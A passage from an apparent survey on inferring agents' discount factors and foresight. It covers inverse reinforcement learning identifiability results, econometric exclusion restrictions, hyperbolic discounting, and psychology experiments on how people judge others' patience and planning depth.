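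When the conditions hold, either no shared reward function fits, or exactly one does, up to a constant. Observers cannot recover the constant because adding the same amount to every reward, such as 5 points, changes no choice. In the numerical test, including the behaviour of an agent with γ = 0.25 was enough to recover the rewards, with errors about ten times smaller than before.

In practice, the observer must estimate the policies from limited data, and Cao and colleagues warn that small errors can become large ones if the equations are poorly conditioned. For example, two agents with γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.94 in the same environment would be a poor pair because their behaviour would hardly differ.

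The theorem takes the discount factors as given, which is a bigger limitation for anyone studying time horizons. Yao and colleagues show what can go wrong when these are unknown, using a small test problem in which experts chose between a likelier reward and a larger one. With two experts, every pair of discount factors the researchers tried came with exactly one reward function that explained both experts perfectly, but about 40% of these reward functions transferred badly to new tasks. A reward function can therefore be the only one that fits and still be wrong if the assumed discount factors are wrong.

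Adding a third expert solved the problem. In this test and two others, the researchers tried all combinations of three discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination could explain all three experts' behaviour. More experts help because each one adds an equation for every action in every situation, but only one new unknown per situation. With enough experts, wrong discount factors usually lead to contradictions.

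These were small artificial worlds in which the researchers knew the experts' policies exactly. Their other algorithm, for experts who never make mistakes, ranked the experts correctly by patience but did not recover their exact discount factors. In the small test problem, it estimated them at about 0, 0.35 and 1. With this kind of data, it is safer to rank experts by patience than to estimate each one's discount factor.

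### Using a deadline

A known deadline can help when observing a single agent. At the last step, the agent has no future rewards to consider, so its choices show how it ranks the immediate ones. Its earlier choices can then be compared with this ranking to infer how future rewards affect its decisions.

Suppose an agent has a softmax weight of 0.1. At the last step, it picks 20 points over 10 about 73% of the time, and 10 points over nothing just as often, whatever its discount factor γ. One step earlier, it can take 10 points at once or 20 points at the last step. It chooses the 20 about 73% of the time if γ is 1, 69% if γ is 0.9, 65% if γ is 0.8, and only 27% if it is fully myopic. The observer already knows from the last step how much the agent wants each amount, so any difference between the two steps must come from γ. But she would need several hundred choices to tell 69% from 65%, and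 she has to assume that the agent's tastes don't change between steps.

Cao and colleagues prove a related result for recovering rewards when the observer knows the discount factor. The result requires that the rewards don't change over time and that the observer knows what the agent receives at the end. The agent must also be able to reach every situation in the same number of steps, and its possible courses of action must differ enough in how long the agent spends in each situation. The observer then needs to see many runs up to the deadline, because the agent's policy differs at every step.

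### What economists use

Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people who repeatedly choose among a few options when each choice affects later ones. Choices alone can't determine the discount factor γ, because for any value from 0 up to 1, there are preferences that explain the data equally well. Abbring and Daljord (2018) say in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that researchers have therefore usually fixed γ at a plausible value, such as 0.95, or made convenient assumptions about the form of people's preferences.

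A better solution is an exclusion restriction. The researcher looks for something that affects what people expect to gain later from a choice but not what they gain now, such as a bridge closure further along a driver's route or the points in a petrol loyalty scheme. A customer's points do not change what a tank of petrol is worth to her today, so a myopic customer would buy equally often whatever her balance. In one scheme that Abbring and Daljord describe, customers bought more often as their points built up, which suggests they were looking ahead to the rewards.

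Another example is a US health insurance plan for prescription drugs. Patients paid 25% of any extra cost while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A myopic patient would cut back only after passing $2,510, while a forward-looking patient who was close to that limit late in the year would cut back before reaching it. This inference depends on a given drug being worth as much to someone who has spent $2,400 as to someone who has spent $1,000. That may be false if the patient who has spent more is sicker.

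Abbring and Daljord prove that one such restriction may not be enough to determine the discount factor. The restriction gives an equation in which γ is the only unknown, but the equation can have several solutions. In one of their examples, with two options and three situations, the same choices fit exactly with γ = 0.34, an effective horizon of 1.5 steps, and with γ = 0.95, a horizon of 20 steps. Both fit because the response to a change depends on how much the person cares about the next period and on how much is at stake there. A person who cares little about a large difference can therefore respond in the same way as someone who cares a lot about a small one, and the estimated difference itself changes with γ.

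Under mild conditions, though, only a finite number of discount factors can fit, apart from values very close to 1. Abbring and Daljord also give a bound that depends on how long a choice affects the person's prospects. Suppose that, whatever the person chooses now, repeating some reference action for the next ρ periods would lead to the same prospects. Then at most ρ discount factors fit. If one period is enough, as in problems where the person can stop for good or start afresh, only one can fit. Researchers can also combine several restrictions, since the true discount factor must satisfy all of them. If no value does, at least one assumption is wrong.

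All this still depends on assumptions, such as the softmax rule, about how people's choices vary at random. Abbring and Daljord report an earlier result that every discount factor fits again if researchers assume almost nothing about this randomness. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of related models, adds that applied studies often combine an exclusion restriction with a specific formula for payoffs. It is then unclear how much each contributes to the estimate.

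### Other discount functions

Discounting is harder to infer if the agent may not discount exponentially. In a common model of present bias, people apply a one-off discount to everything after the present, as well as a constant discount for each period. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses two exclusion restrictions to estimate the two discounts. With three periods, an observer can infer only the product of the discounts from choices in the second, because just one later period remains. A product of 0.72 could mean a one-off discount of 0.8 and a constant one of 0.9, or the reverse. Choices in the first period, when two later periods remain, help to separate the two discounts.

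An observer of a hyperbolic agent must also decide how the agent handles its own inconsistency. Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefits one step later give 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so buying looks worthwhile. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home.

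This agent might stick to its plan and exercise, or it might buy the membership and never use it. If it foresees that it will go home instead of exercising, it will not buy the membership. All three behaviours fit the same discount function, and two of them also fit exponential discounting with the same rewards. An exponential agent will buy the membership and exercise if γ is above about 0.59, and will not buy it if γ is below that. An exponential agent that never errs would buy a membership and leave it unused only if its rewards were different, for example if it enjoyed being a member.

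Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited observation of an agent with non-exponential discounting is generally not enough to work out which policy would best serve its preferences. Their analysis mostly covers environments in which every run eventually ends, because the sum of hyperbolically discounted rewards can otherwise be infinite.

### Why a shorter assumed horizon can predict better

The discount factor that best predicts an agent's actions may not be the agent's own. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) studied simulated experts with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 in four kinds of grid world. They inferred the experts' rewards using different assumed discount factors, then counted the situations in which the resulting policy chose a different action from the expert. In all four tasks, and with every amount of data they tried,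 the best assumed discount factor was lower than 0.99. They call this value the "effective" discount factor or horizon, but it is a setting in the observer's method and is not calculated from the agent's own γ.

The explanation is overfitting, which means fitting the quirks of a small sample. With a long horizon, distant rewards can justify many different policies, so it is easy to find one that matches the few observed actions but is wrong elsewhere. A shorter horizon leaves fewer candidates. Xu and colleagues express the trade-off as an upper limit on how much worse the inferred policy can be than the expert's:

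2R/(1−γ̂)² · √(log(|S||Π|/2δ)/(2N)) + (γ₀−γ̂)R/((1−γ₀)(1−γ̂))

Here γ₀ is the expert's discount factor and γ̂ is the assumed one. R is the largest possible reward, N is the number of observed actions, |S| is the number of situations, |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal under γ̂, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The first term is the error from limited data, which grows as γ̂ rises and shrinks as N grows. The second term is the error from assuming too short a horizon, which falls to zero when γ̂ reaches γ₀.

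The formula explains the direction of the effect but is too loose to use for choosing γ̂. With γ₀ = 0.99, the worst possible loss is 100R, and the formula already allows a loss of up to 90R when γ̂ = 0.9. The researchers instead chose γ̂ by cross-validation. They inferred rewards from 80% of the data using 20 different discount factors and kept the discount factor that best predicted the other 20%. This worked almost as well as choosing γ̂ with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

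The best γ̂ was high when data were very scarce, fell as the amount of data grew, and later rose again. Xu and colleagues suggest that, with very few observations, the main need is to guess what the expert would do in situations it has not yet visited, and a long horizon helps with that. With somewhat more data, overfitting becomes the bigger concern, then fades as the data accumulate.

Assuming a short horizon can narrow the set of candidate policies only if the rewards are restricted too. With unrestricted rewards, any policy can be optimal for a myopic agent, so assuming γ = 0 would rule nothing out. Xu and colleagues therefore consider only reward functions with a single best immediate action in each situation, and they calculate that just one policy is then possible at γ = 0. That count is correct only if the best immediate action is the same under every reward function they consider.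 In the experiments, one of their two methods could give each situation its own reward, and with plenty of data it matched the expert well even at very low discount factors. The other method had to build rewards from a few features of the situation, and it performed poorly at those discount factors.

An observer who picks the discount factor that predicts best may therefore underestimate the agent's patience. She would have done so in every task in these experiments, where the experts' effective horizon was always 100 steps.

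## How people read temptation and foresight in others' actions

People often judge how far-sighted someone is from only a few actions, much less evidence than most formal methods need. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) studies how they do this by comparing observers' judgements with the results of an inverse-planning program. The observers and the program had the same evidence, a grid map showing the path someone had taken to a place to eat.

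### Two walks past a donut shop

The map has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point, and the shortest path to the cafe passes D2. Alice starts along this path but stops at D2 and eats there. Beth takes a longer route that avoids D2, and eats at the cafe.

Alice's walk looks like a mistake whatever she wanted. If she wanted a donut, she should have gone to D1, and if she wanted to eat at the cafe, she should have kept walking. Hyperbolic discounting can explain her walk because it allows a preference to reverse as a reward gets closer. Beth discounts in the same way but, unlike Alice, she foresees the reversal.

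A naive agent, such as Alice, expects its preferences to stay the same. A sophisticated agent, such as Beth, correctly predicts what it will prefer at each later point. In the earlier gym example, the agent that buys a membership and never uses it is naive, and the one that decides not to buy one is sophisticated.

Some invented numbers show how the two walks arise. Suppose both women have a discount rate of k = 1 per step, and value a donut at 10 and a meal at the cafe at 22. D1 is 5 steps from the start and D2 is 6. The cafe is 9 steps away by the short route and 11 by the long one, which stays far from both donut shops. The table gives the present value of each option.

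| Position | Donut at D1 | Donut at D2 | Cafe by short route | Cafe by long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.67 | 1.43 | 2.20 | 1.83 |
| One step from D2 | not nearby | 5.00 | 4.40 | not nearby |

At the start, Alice likes the short route to the cafe best. One step from D2, she values the donut more than the meal, so she stops. Beth knows that she too would stop there, so for her the short route leads to a donut worth 1.43. The long route gives her the best outcome she can actually reach.

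If the long route were blocked, Beth would go straight to D1. An observer who saw only that walk might conclude that she simply likes donuts, even though she looked further ahead than Alice did.

In the formal model, both agents must predict their own later actions to value a route, and they differ only in how they do this. When predicting a later choice, the naive agent still counts delays from the present, so it treats a donut that will be one step away at that point as if it were six steps away. The sophisticated agent restarts the count at each future step, as it will when it gets there. Evans and colleagues also gave each restaurant two rewards, one on arrival and one a step later, so that a restaurant could be especially tempting at close range.

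### What the two walks reveal

The program's candidate agents differed in how much they valued each restaurant, what they believed about it, how steeply they discounted, how erratic they were, and whether they were naive, sophisticated or non-discounting.

Under the assumption that Alice knew the map, the program produced two explanations for her walk, that she was naive or that her choices were very erratic. If she was naive, she must have valued the cafe more than the donut shop, since she headed for it, but not by enough to resist the donut. With the invented distances above and k = 1, someone who values a donut at 10 would have to value the cafe meal at between 16.7 and 25.

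Beth's detour also makes sense only for some combinations of the meal's value and her discount rate, k. If the meal is worth 22 and k is below about 0.67, she can walk past D2 without being tempted, so she has no reason to take the long route. An observer who knew what both meals were worth to her could infer from the detour that k was above about 0.67.

An exponential discounter who knows the map and never makes mistakes would take neither path, because she would not change her mind at D2 and a longer route to the cafe would only delay her meal. The two paths are therefore unusually informative about the shape of an agent's discounting, provided the observer can rule out ignorance, carelessness and unusual tastes.

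### How observers explained the walks

In the first experiment, Evans and colleagues removed most of these alternatives. They told 120 people that the agent knew the restaurants, and showed them two earlier trips on which the agent had gone directly to the cafe. One group then saw Alice's walk, the other saw Beth's, and both rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation received the highest rating for Alice, and avoiding temptation the highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting a change, enjoying a long walk or preferring donuts.

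The list of explanations included temptation, so these observers didn't have to think of it themselves. But the researchers had drawn the list from explanations that people often gave in a pilot study, so people do think of it unprompted.

The second experiment gave observers much less information. They saw no earlier trips, and the agent might be wrong about which restaurants were open. The two donut shops on Alice's walk might also differ in quality, and Beth might not have known that the noodle shop was closed. This time, 31 observers explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's, writing in their own words.

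The observers now favoured false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation as explanations. Some thought Alice had not known about the closer donut shop, or that she liked the second one better. Others thought Beth had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the cafe. For each walk, the program's three most likely explanations matched the observers'.

The program ranked temptation low because temptation explains the walks only if the agent's values fall within a narrow range. If Alice just likes D2's donuts better than D1's, her walk makes sense for a much wider range of values, including any low value for the cafe. Bayesian inference gives more weight to explanations that work for a wider range of values, and the observers' answers followed the same pattern.

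The two experiments differed in whether observers knew that the agent was well informed, whether they had seen earlier trips to the cafe, and whether they chose from a list or wrote freely. Any of these differences could have contributed to the change, so the results don't show that observers see temptation only when they know that the agent is well informed.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same agent make three trips and judged which place it preferred. It ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, taking Beth's detour on the way to the cafe. Someone who counted visits would choose the donut shop, as did a version of the program without time inconsistency, which had to treat the detour as random error. The full program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, and a higher one when the researchers lowered the prior probability of very erratic behaviour.

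Among the observers, 54% chose the cafe. Evans and colleagues take this as agreement with the program, but it is weak evidence. Even their reported margin of error, 7 percentage points, includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, the usual 95% margin for 50 people would be about 14 points. The result does suggest that many people don't just count visits, since nearly all of them would have chosen the donut shop if they did. But they may have found the question hard and guessed.

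Alice and Beth were also fictional, so inferences about their preferences could not be checked against real ones. The experiments show that people and the program reason in similar ways, but not that either would be right about an actual person. The researchers call for testing such programs against standards other than human judgement.

### Predicting whether an opponent looks ahead

Temptation is about how an agent values rewards at different distances. Psychologists have used short games to study a separate question, whether people expect others to think several steps ahead. Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang introduced the best-known version in 2002. The game starts in cell A and can move through B and C to D. The first player decides whether to leave A, the second whether to leave B, and the first again whether to leave C. The game ends when a player chooses to stay or when play reaches D, and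 both players collect the points in the final cell.

Zhang, Hedden and Chia (2012), in *Perspective-Taking and Depth of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Sequential-Move Games*, give an example in which it matters how far ahead the second player looks:

| Cell | Who can move on | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First player | 2 | does not affect the choice |
| B | Second player | 1 | 2 |
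| C | First player | 3 | 4 |
| D | Nobody | 4 | 1 |

A myopic second player compares her 2 points in B with the 4 in C and moves to C. A "predictive" one realises that the first player would then move from C to D, leaving her with 1 point, so she stays in B. The first player has to work out which kind of opponent he faces. He should leave A if she is myopic, because he will end up with 4 points, but stay there and keep his 2 if she is predictive, because leaving would earn him only 1.

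"Myopic" means something slightly different here than elsewhere, since this opponent does consider the next cell but does not plan a step further. Discounting can hardly matter, because nobody collects points until the game ends a few moments later.

In the first of Hedden and Zhang's experiments, 70 people played against an opponent who was either myopic or predictive. Before each decision, they predicted what the opponent would do in B. They tended to assume at first that the opponent was myopic, and revised this as they saw her play. But even near the end, many players still expected a myopic opponent.

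To find out why, Zhang and colleagues compared first players with second players. Both had to make the same calculation about the move in B, but first players had to anticipate it as the opponent's move, while second players had to plan it as their own. The opponent was a computer program that always looked ahead, though the players believed it was another student. After excluding people who made too many errors on easy games, the researchers had 28 first players, whose data came from one of the 2002 experiments, and 36 second players.

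Most people in both roles started out reasoning myopically. Over 32 games that distinguished myopic from predictive reasoning, 43% of first players (12 people) and 64% of second players (23 people) switched to predictive reasoning and kept to it. From the ninth game onwards, first players gave predictive answers about 65% as often as second players.

The two roles differed in how many people ever made the change, but not detectably in when they made it or how well they acted on their predictions. The first players even had more reason to learn, because they saw their wrong predictions fail about twice as often.

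Some of these people could probably have made the calculation for themselves but did not expect their opponent to make it. An observer who does the same will underestimate how far ahead other people plan. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra layer of thought required of the first player, who has to consider that the opponent is already thinking about the first player's next move.

Telling people what kind of opponent they face seems to help a lot. In *What Eye Movements Can Tell about Theory of Mind* (Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues, 2012), 23 psychology students played a game with the same structure, in which trapdoors steered a marble into one of four bins. The researchers truthfully told them that they were playing against a computer that would take their last move into account. The students made the right decision about 90% of the time. The instruction may not explain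 the whole difference, because the two studies also differed in other ways, including the pictures, training and scoring.

Meijering and colleagues also recorded where the students looked. The most efficient method is to start with the last decision and work backwards, because each step leaves only one outcome to remember. But the students' eye movements better matched working forwards from the first decision and jumping back when a later step turned out to matter. This takes more memory, because they have to keep several possible outcomes in mind. It may also help explain why people overlook an opponent's foresight, because someone working forwards reaches the opponent's tempting option before the reply that spoils it.

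In competitive games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Goodie, Doshi and Young found in 2012 that people reasoned more deeply about their opponents than the earlier results had suggested. People can therefore infer that others plan ahead, even though in one kind of game they often start by assuming that others are myopic.

### Following an opponent who may change

Adjusting to another person's depth of reasoning is easier when every round gives new evidence. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) studied this in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors and close variants, with 553 people across nine smaller studies. Some played each other and others played computer programs. In a separate check, players could not tell the programs from human opponents.

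The programs reasoned at one of three levels. Suppose Sally has often played paper. At level 0, she repeats it. A level-1 opponent expects this and plays scissors. If Sally reasons at level 2, she expects the scissors and plays rock. To win consistently, a player has to work out the opponent's level and reason exactly one level higher.

Buergi and colleagues model the player as a Bayesian observer who goes through three steps each round:

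1. She keeps track of which moves each player has made most often, giving more weight to recent ones.
2. She works out what an opponent at each level would do, given those habits.
3. She compares these predictions with the actual move and updates her beliefs about the opponent's level.

This is inverse planning with a level of reasoning in place of a discount factor. The model predicted people's moves better than several alternatives, including models in which players only learn which moves have paid off.

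The computer opponent's level of reasoning stayed the same for 40 rounds and could then change without warning. Over 95% of the people who played against it adapted to some extent, and about 80% adapted successfully to all three levels. By the researchers' statistical test, about 78% of players identified the right level. Players scored lower against opponents who reasoned more deeply, but still did better than chance. Their beliefs changed most early in a game, though some people needed much more evidence than others before they adjusted.

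The rock-paper-scissors players did better than those in the three-step games, where fewer than half of the first players learned to expect a predictive opponent. One likely reason is that players see their opponent's move in every round of rock-paper-scissors, while a first player who stays in A in a three-step game never finds out what the opponent would have done.

The levels in this study describe how deeply a player thinks about other people, which the trust-game researchers called depth of thought and kept separate from planning depth. Each round pays off at once, and a player can reason several layers deep about the present round without considering the next. The findings show that people can learn another player's level, but they don't show that people could learn someone's patience as quickly.

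The researchers also scanned some players' brains. A program trained on the scans could predict the model's estimate of how much a player's beliefs had changed in a given round, with an average correlation of 0.82 for people it had not been trained on. In a new, more varied group of 47 people, the correlation was 0.67. This supports the idea that the model's updates correspond to something in the brain, although no one observed them directly.

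### Good plans and lucky results

In everyday life, observers may credit anyone who does well with having planned it, instead of working out how the agent was thinking, as they had to in all these studies. Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome or Strategy?*, tested this with animated films of a mouse looking for a treat in a maze. The mouse knows the layout but not where the treat is, and it can't see into a room until it gets there. A good plan makes the search short on average, but with luck a mouse with a worse plan can find the treat sooner.

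In the first experiment, 12 people rated each mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5, and they based their ratings mostly on how well it planned. They gave nearly the same rating to mice that planned well and found the treat early (4.7) as to mice that planned equally well and found it late (4.6). Mice that took a less efficient route but were lucky received 3.9. An occasional poor move lowered the rating only a little (to 4.1), but mice that also kept forgetting where they had been were rated much lower (3.0).

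In a second experiment, 30 people online watched films, half of which stopped after the mouse had chosen a room but before it found the treat. The results were more mixed than in the first experiment. On average, observers rated good planners higher when they were lucky (4.5) than when they were unlucky (4.1). But the researchers found two groups among the observers. The larger group, of 19 people, judged the mouse's strategy, while the smaller group mostly judged the result.

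| What the mouse did | Strategy group | Outcome group |
|---|---|---|
| Planned well, found the treat late | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Planned well, found the treat early | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Planned less well, found the treat early by luck | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Made a good choice, then the film stopped | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Made a poor choice, then the film stopped | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Wandered about and kept forgetting | 1.1 | 1.3 |

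Reassuringly, both groups recognised a mouse with no plan (last row). But the outcome group rated a good planner 1.6 points lower when it was unlucky, and distinguished good choices from poor ones only after seeing the result. Even the strategy group saw only a small difference between a good and a poor first choice.

Kryven and colleagues grouped observers by their ratings, so the groups' ratings were bound to differ somewhat. The observers' explanations of how they had decided are better evidence. Two raters who read these explanations agreed that eight observers had judged by results, and all eight were in the outcome group.

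These people may have been more reasonable than they seem. The researchers suggest that some of them thought the mouse could smell the treat. The researchers had created the "lucky" mice by giving them correct information about where the treat was, so observers were right if they decided that such a mouse knew something, even though knowing is not the same as planning well.

Later work supports the division between plans and results, and begins to explain it. In *Attributed Intelligence*, a thesis based on five experiments, Kryven (2018) found that most people credit efficient planning and a minority credit the outcome. Kryven also measured the observers' own planning and found that most could plan well one to five decisions ahead, and that the weaker planners were more likely to judge others by results.

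*Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) found in three further experiments that people use both plans and outcomes as evidence, and that they still judge the plan when they can't see the outcome. How much weight each person gave to plans and outcomes correlated with a measure of cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a first intuition before accepting it. The researchers conclude that people judge by plans when they have enough context and mental capacity, and fall back on outcomes when they don't.

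All these observers rated intelligence. They were not asked how far ahead the mouse was looking or how patient it was. If they judge foresight in the same way, those who rely on outcomes will call a myopic agent far-sighted after a lucky result. Careful observers could also have trouble, because they may need to work out a plan that reaches six decisions ahead in order to recognise it, and many people in these studies could not.

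### Cues to foresight and how to check them

Results are a poor guide to foresight, so observers do better to look at what an agent did before the result was known. An early sacrifice is one useful sign. When Beth walks further than she has to, or a first player stays in A although C and D offer more points, the choice makes sense only in view of something that would have happened later. This suggests that the agent planned at least as far ahead as that event.

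Observers can also learn something about how much an agent values the later reward from the length of the route it accepts. With the invented numbers above, Beth would accept a 12-step route to the cafe, but would give up and go to D1 if the route took 13 steps. As with any single choice, seeing her accept one route shows only which side of a threshold she is on.

A detour could have other explanations, such as Beth liking long walks. Her earlier direct trips to the cafe make this less likely, which is one reason the observers in the first restaurant experiment had an easier task. Closing D2 for the day would test the temptation explanation more directly. If Beth knows that D2 is closed, she should take the short route unless she has some reason for the detour other than avoiding temptation.

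Beth's detour is also a mild form of commitment, which means putting an option out of one's own reach. An agent whose preferences stay the same over time has no reason to do this unless it affects how others behave. Someone who leaves her bank card at home before walking past the shops probably expects to be tempted. Beth discounts exactly as steeply as Alice, though observers may be inclined to call her patient because she commits. Commitment is evidence of foresight, because the agent predicts its own impatience, and, if anything, of a high k.

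A reversal near a reward points to time inconsistency. Simple impatience would not produce Alice's walk, because an impatient exponential discounter who knew the map would have gone to D1 from the start. The main alternative explanation is that she learned something on the way, which an observer can test by telling her that D1 is open. If she hadn't known, she should go straight there next time, but if she is naive, she will set off for the cafe again and stop at D2.

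An agent can also have foresight without showing any of these signs. When the long route is blocked, Beth walks directly to D1, as any donut lover would, without taking a detour or reversing her decision. A sophisticated agent that sees no way to avoid temptation may give in at once, and to an observer it will look like an agent that never thought about the future.

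## How people learn how patient someone else is

Dozens of choices give much better evidence of someone's patience than a single walk to a restaurant. Psychologists use a three-part task to study how people use such evidence. Participants first make a series of intertemporal choices for themselves. They then predict what a partner would choose from similar offers, and after each prediction they find out what the partner chose. Finally, they choose for themselves again, which shows whether learning about the partner has changed their own patience.

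In most of these experiments the partner is a computer program that participants take for a person. This lets the researchers set the partner's discount rate, k, and check the predictions against it.

### Estimating two discount rates

Every offer separates people who would wait from people who would not. Under hyperbolic discounting, a sum today and a larger sum later are worth the same to someone whose discount rate is

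k = (later sum ÷ sum today − 1) ÷ delay

Anyone with a lower k waits, and anyone with a higher k takes the money today. The table shows three offers to an observer with k = 0.01 per day and a partner with k = 0.1 per day.

| Offer | Dividing value of k | Observer (k = 0.01) | Partner (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 today or £11 in 50 days | 0.002 | takes £10 | takes £10 |
| £10 today or £15 in 20 days | 0.025 | waits | takes £10 |
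| £5 today or £15 in 10 days | 0.2 | waits | waits |

Real choices also vary at random. Someone who accepts the same delayed offer 60% of the time may be close to indifferent, or may just be erratic. Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016), in *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, separated these possibilities by varying the amounts and delays. Half of the 60 opening choices came from a standard set. For the other half, a program selected each offer in turn as the one most likely to narrow down the participant's discount rate, k.

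To find out how patient a participant thinks her partner is, researchers take the formula they fit to her own choices and fit it to her predictions of the partner's choices. They usually set the partner's discount rate, k, about ten times higher or lower than the participant's and make the partner's choices slightly erratic.

### How accurately people predict

In *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues (2015) tested 27 people, who each made 100 choices for themselves before predicting a partner's. Each participant made predictions until 85% of the last 20 were right, or until they had made 60. Participants learned quickly, and the discount rate (k) implied by their predictions showed no detectable bias towards their own.

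In *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence*, Reiter, Moutoussis and colleagues (2021) gave the task to 784 people aged 14 to 24, including most of those in the 2016 study. They required less accuracy, letting participants stop once eight of their last ten predictions were right, with a minimum of 20 predictions and a maximum of 60.

*Older adults are relatively more susceptible to impulsive social influence* (Su, Garvert and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct figures on accuracy, because every participant made the same number of predictions. It compared 76 people aged 18 to 36 with 78 people aged 60 to 80. Participants completed five blocks of 50 trials. They chose for themselves in the first, third and fifth blocks, and in the other two they predicted the choices of two partners, one more impulsive than they were and one more patient.

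| | More impulsive partner | More patient partner |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 83% correct | 86% correct |
| Older adults | 82% correct | 85% correct |

The small advantage with patient partners was statistically reliable, but the difference between age groups was not. Even so, older adults were about 0.6 points less confident, on a scale from 0 to 10, that they had learned the partners' preferences.

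Su and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% that random guessing would give. A tougher comparison is self-projection, which means predicting that others will choose as you would. The dividing values of k in the prediction blocks were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.0001 to 1. If the participant's k is 0.01 and the partner's is 0.1, only about a quarter of the offers have dividing values between the two, and the participant and partner would choose differently only on those. A participant who learned nothing and always predicted her own choice would therefore be right about 75% of the time. People beat that figure by roughly 10 percentage points, compared with 35 for random guessing.

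By the same calculation, the adolescents' threshold seems easy to meet. Someone who is right 75% of the time will get at least eight out of ten in about half of all runs of ten, so meeting the threshold is weak evidence that a particular teenager had learned much about the partner.

People can also learn about a real partner. In *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, Piva, Velnoskey and colleagues (2019) paired patient participants with impatient ones and had each learn the other's choices. The 20 participants predicted 89% of their partner's choices correctly on average, though the study included only people who reached 80%. When these participants later chose on their partner's behalf, a model with separate discount rates for self and partner fitted their choices better than a model with one rate for both.

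### How far the observer's own patience moves

Learning about a partner tends to change the learner. Garvert and colleagues measured the change as a fraction of the distance between the two people:

shift = (log k after − log k before) ÷ (log k of partner − log k before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the observer has become as patient as she believes her partner to be. If she starts at k = 0.01 and ends at 0.016, with a partner at 0.1, the shift is about 0.2. On average, people moved towards their partner.

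Participants' own discount rates (k) also drifted toward the partner's when the researchers told them that the partner was a computer, so a wish to fit in with other people is a less likely explanation. In another test, participants saw each offer as a dot on a graph of delay against relative amount and had to learn which side of an invisible line it was on. The offers were equivalent and participants made the same responses, but they did so without thinking about anyone's preferences. Their own k did not change, so repeating the partner's answers is not enough to cause the drift.

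In a second experiment, learning about one person also distorted what participants believed about another. Participants learned the preferences of one partner and then those of a second. If the first partner was more patient than the participant, the second was less patient, and vice versa. Participants' own discount rates (k) moved towards the second partner's, and so did their estimates of the first partner's k, although the first partner had not changed.

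Among the adolescents, drift was slightly weaker at older ages, but age accounted for only about 1% of the variation (a correlation of −0.10). Drift also declined among the 569 participants who took the test again about a year and a half later, which is better evidence for a change with age. Participants drifted further towards partners who were more patient than they were.

Reiter and colleagues attribute the effect of age to uncertainty. Younger participants chose less consistently, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that they were less sure how patient they wanted to be. The model, which Moutoussis and colleagues developed, treats a person's k as a belief about her own taste. She draws a slightly different k from this belief at each choice, and she revises the belief when she learns about someone relevant. The share of the distance that she should move towards the partner is

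U² ÷ (U² + 2R² + P²)

U is her uncertainty about her own log k, P is her uncertainty about her partner's, and R is how widely preferences vary among the people she compares herself with. If R is 1 and P is 0.5, she should move 10% of the way toward her partner's log k when U is 0.5, and 31% of the way when U is 1. In the second case, if her partner's k were ten times hers, her own k would double.

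The adolescents' estimated uncertainty correlated with their drift, at over 0.50, and statistically accounted for the effect of age. But regression to the mean might also explain the correlation. In two thirds of cases, the researchers set the partner's k to differ from the participant's in the direction of the population average. Extreme first measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, so some participants would have seemed to drift towards the partner anyway. This would happen most to erratic choosers, whose first measurements were the least reliable. The study had no control group without a partner, so it cannot show how much of the drift arose this way.

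In the 2024 study, younger and older adults shifted their own preferences towards the patient partner's to a similar degree. Older adults also shifted towards the impulsive partner's preferences, while younger adults on average did not. How well people had learned a partner's preferences did not predict how far their own shifted. The study compared different people at one time, so the difference between the age groups could be generational rather than an effect of ageing.

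Su and colleagues measured drift as the difference between the whole distributions of a person's k before and after learning, and gave it a positive sign if the average had moved towards the partner. The median drift was 0.37 for patient partners and 0.12 for impulsive ones. These numbers are not comparable with the shifts in the 2015 study, because they are not fractions of the distance to the partner and they also rise if someone only becomes more certain of her own k.

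Brain damage can also affect learning and drift differently. *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence* (Su, Garvert and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the middle of the forehead. Compared with healthy people, these patients predicted partners' choices slightly less accurately, at about 80% correct, but drifted further towards impulsive partners.

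### Why an ideal learner might have both biases

The false-consensus bias is the tendency to overestimate how much others resemble oneself. Devaine and Daunizeau (2017) argue in *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness* that someone who learned as well as possible would show this bias and also drift towards other people's attitudes.

Their argument assumes that each environment has a best way to discount. Where promised rewards often fail to arrive, for example, it pays to discount steeply. Nobody knows the best rate, so each person starts with an inborn expectation and corrects it through her own patchy experience. Both biases then follow:

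1. The observer's attitude is her best estimate of the right rate.
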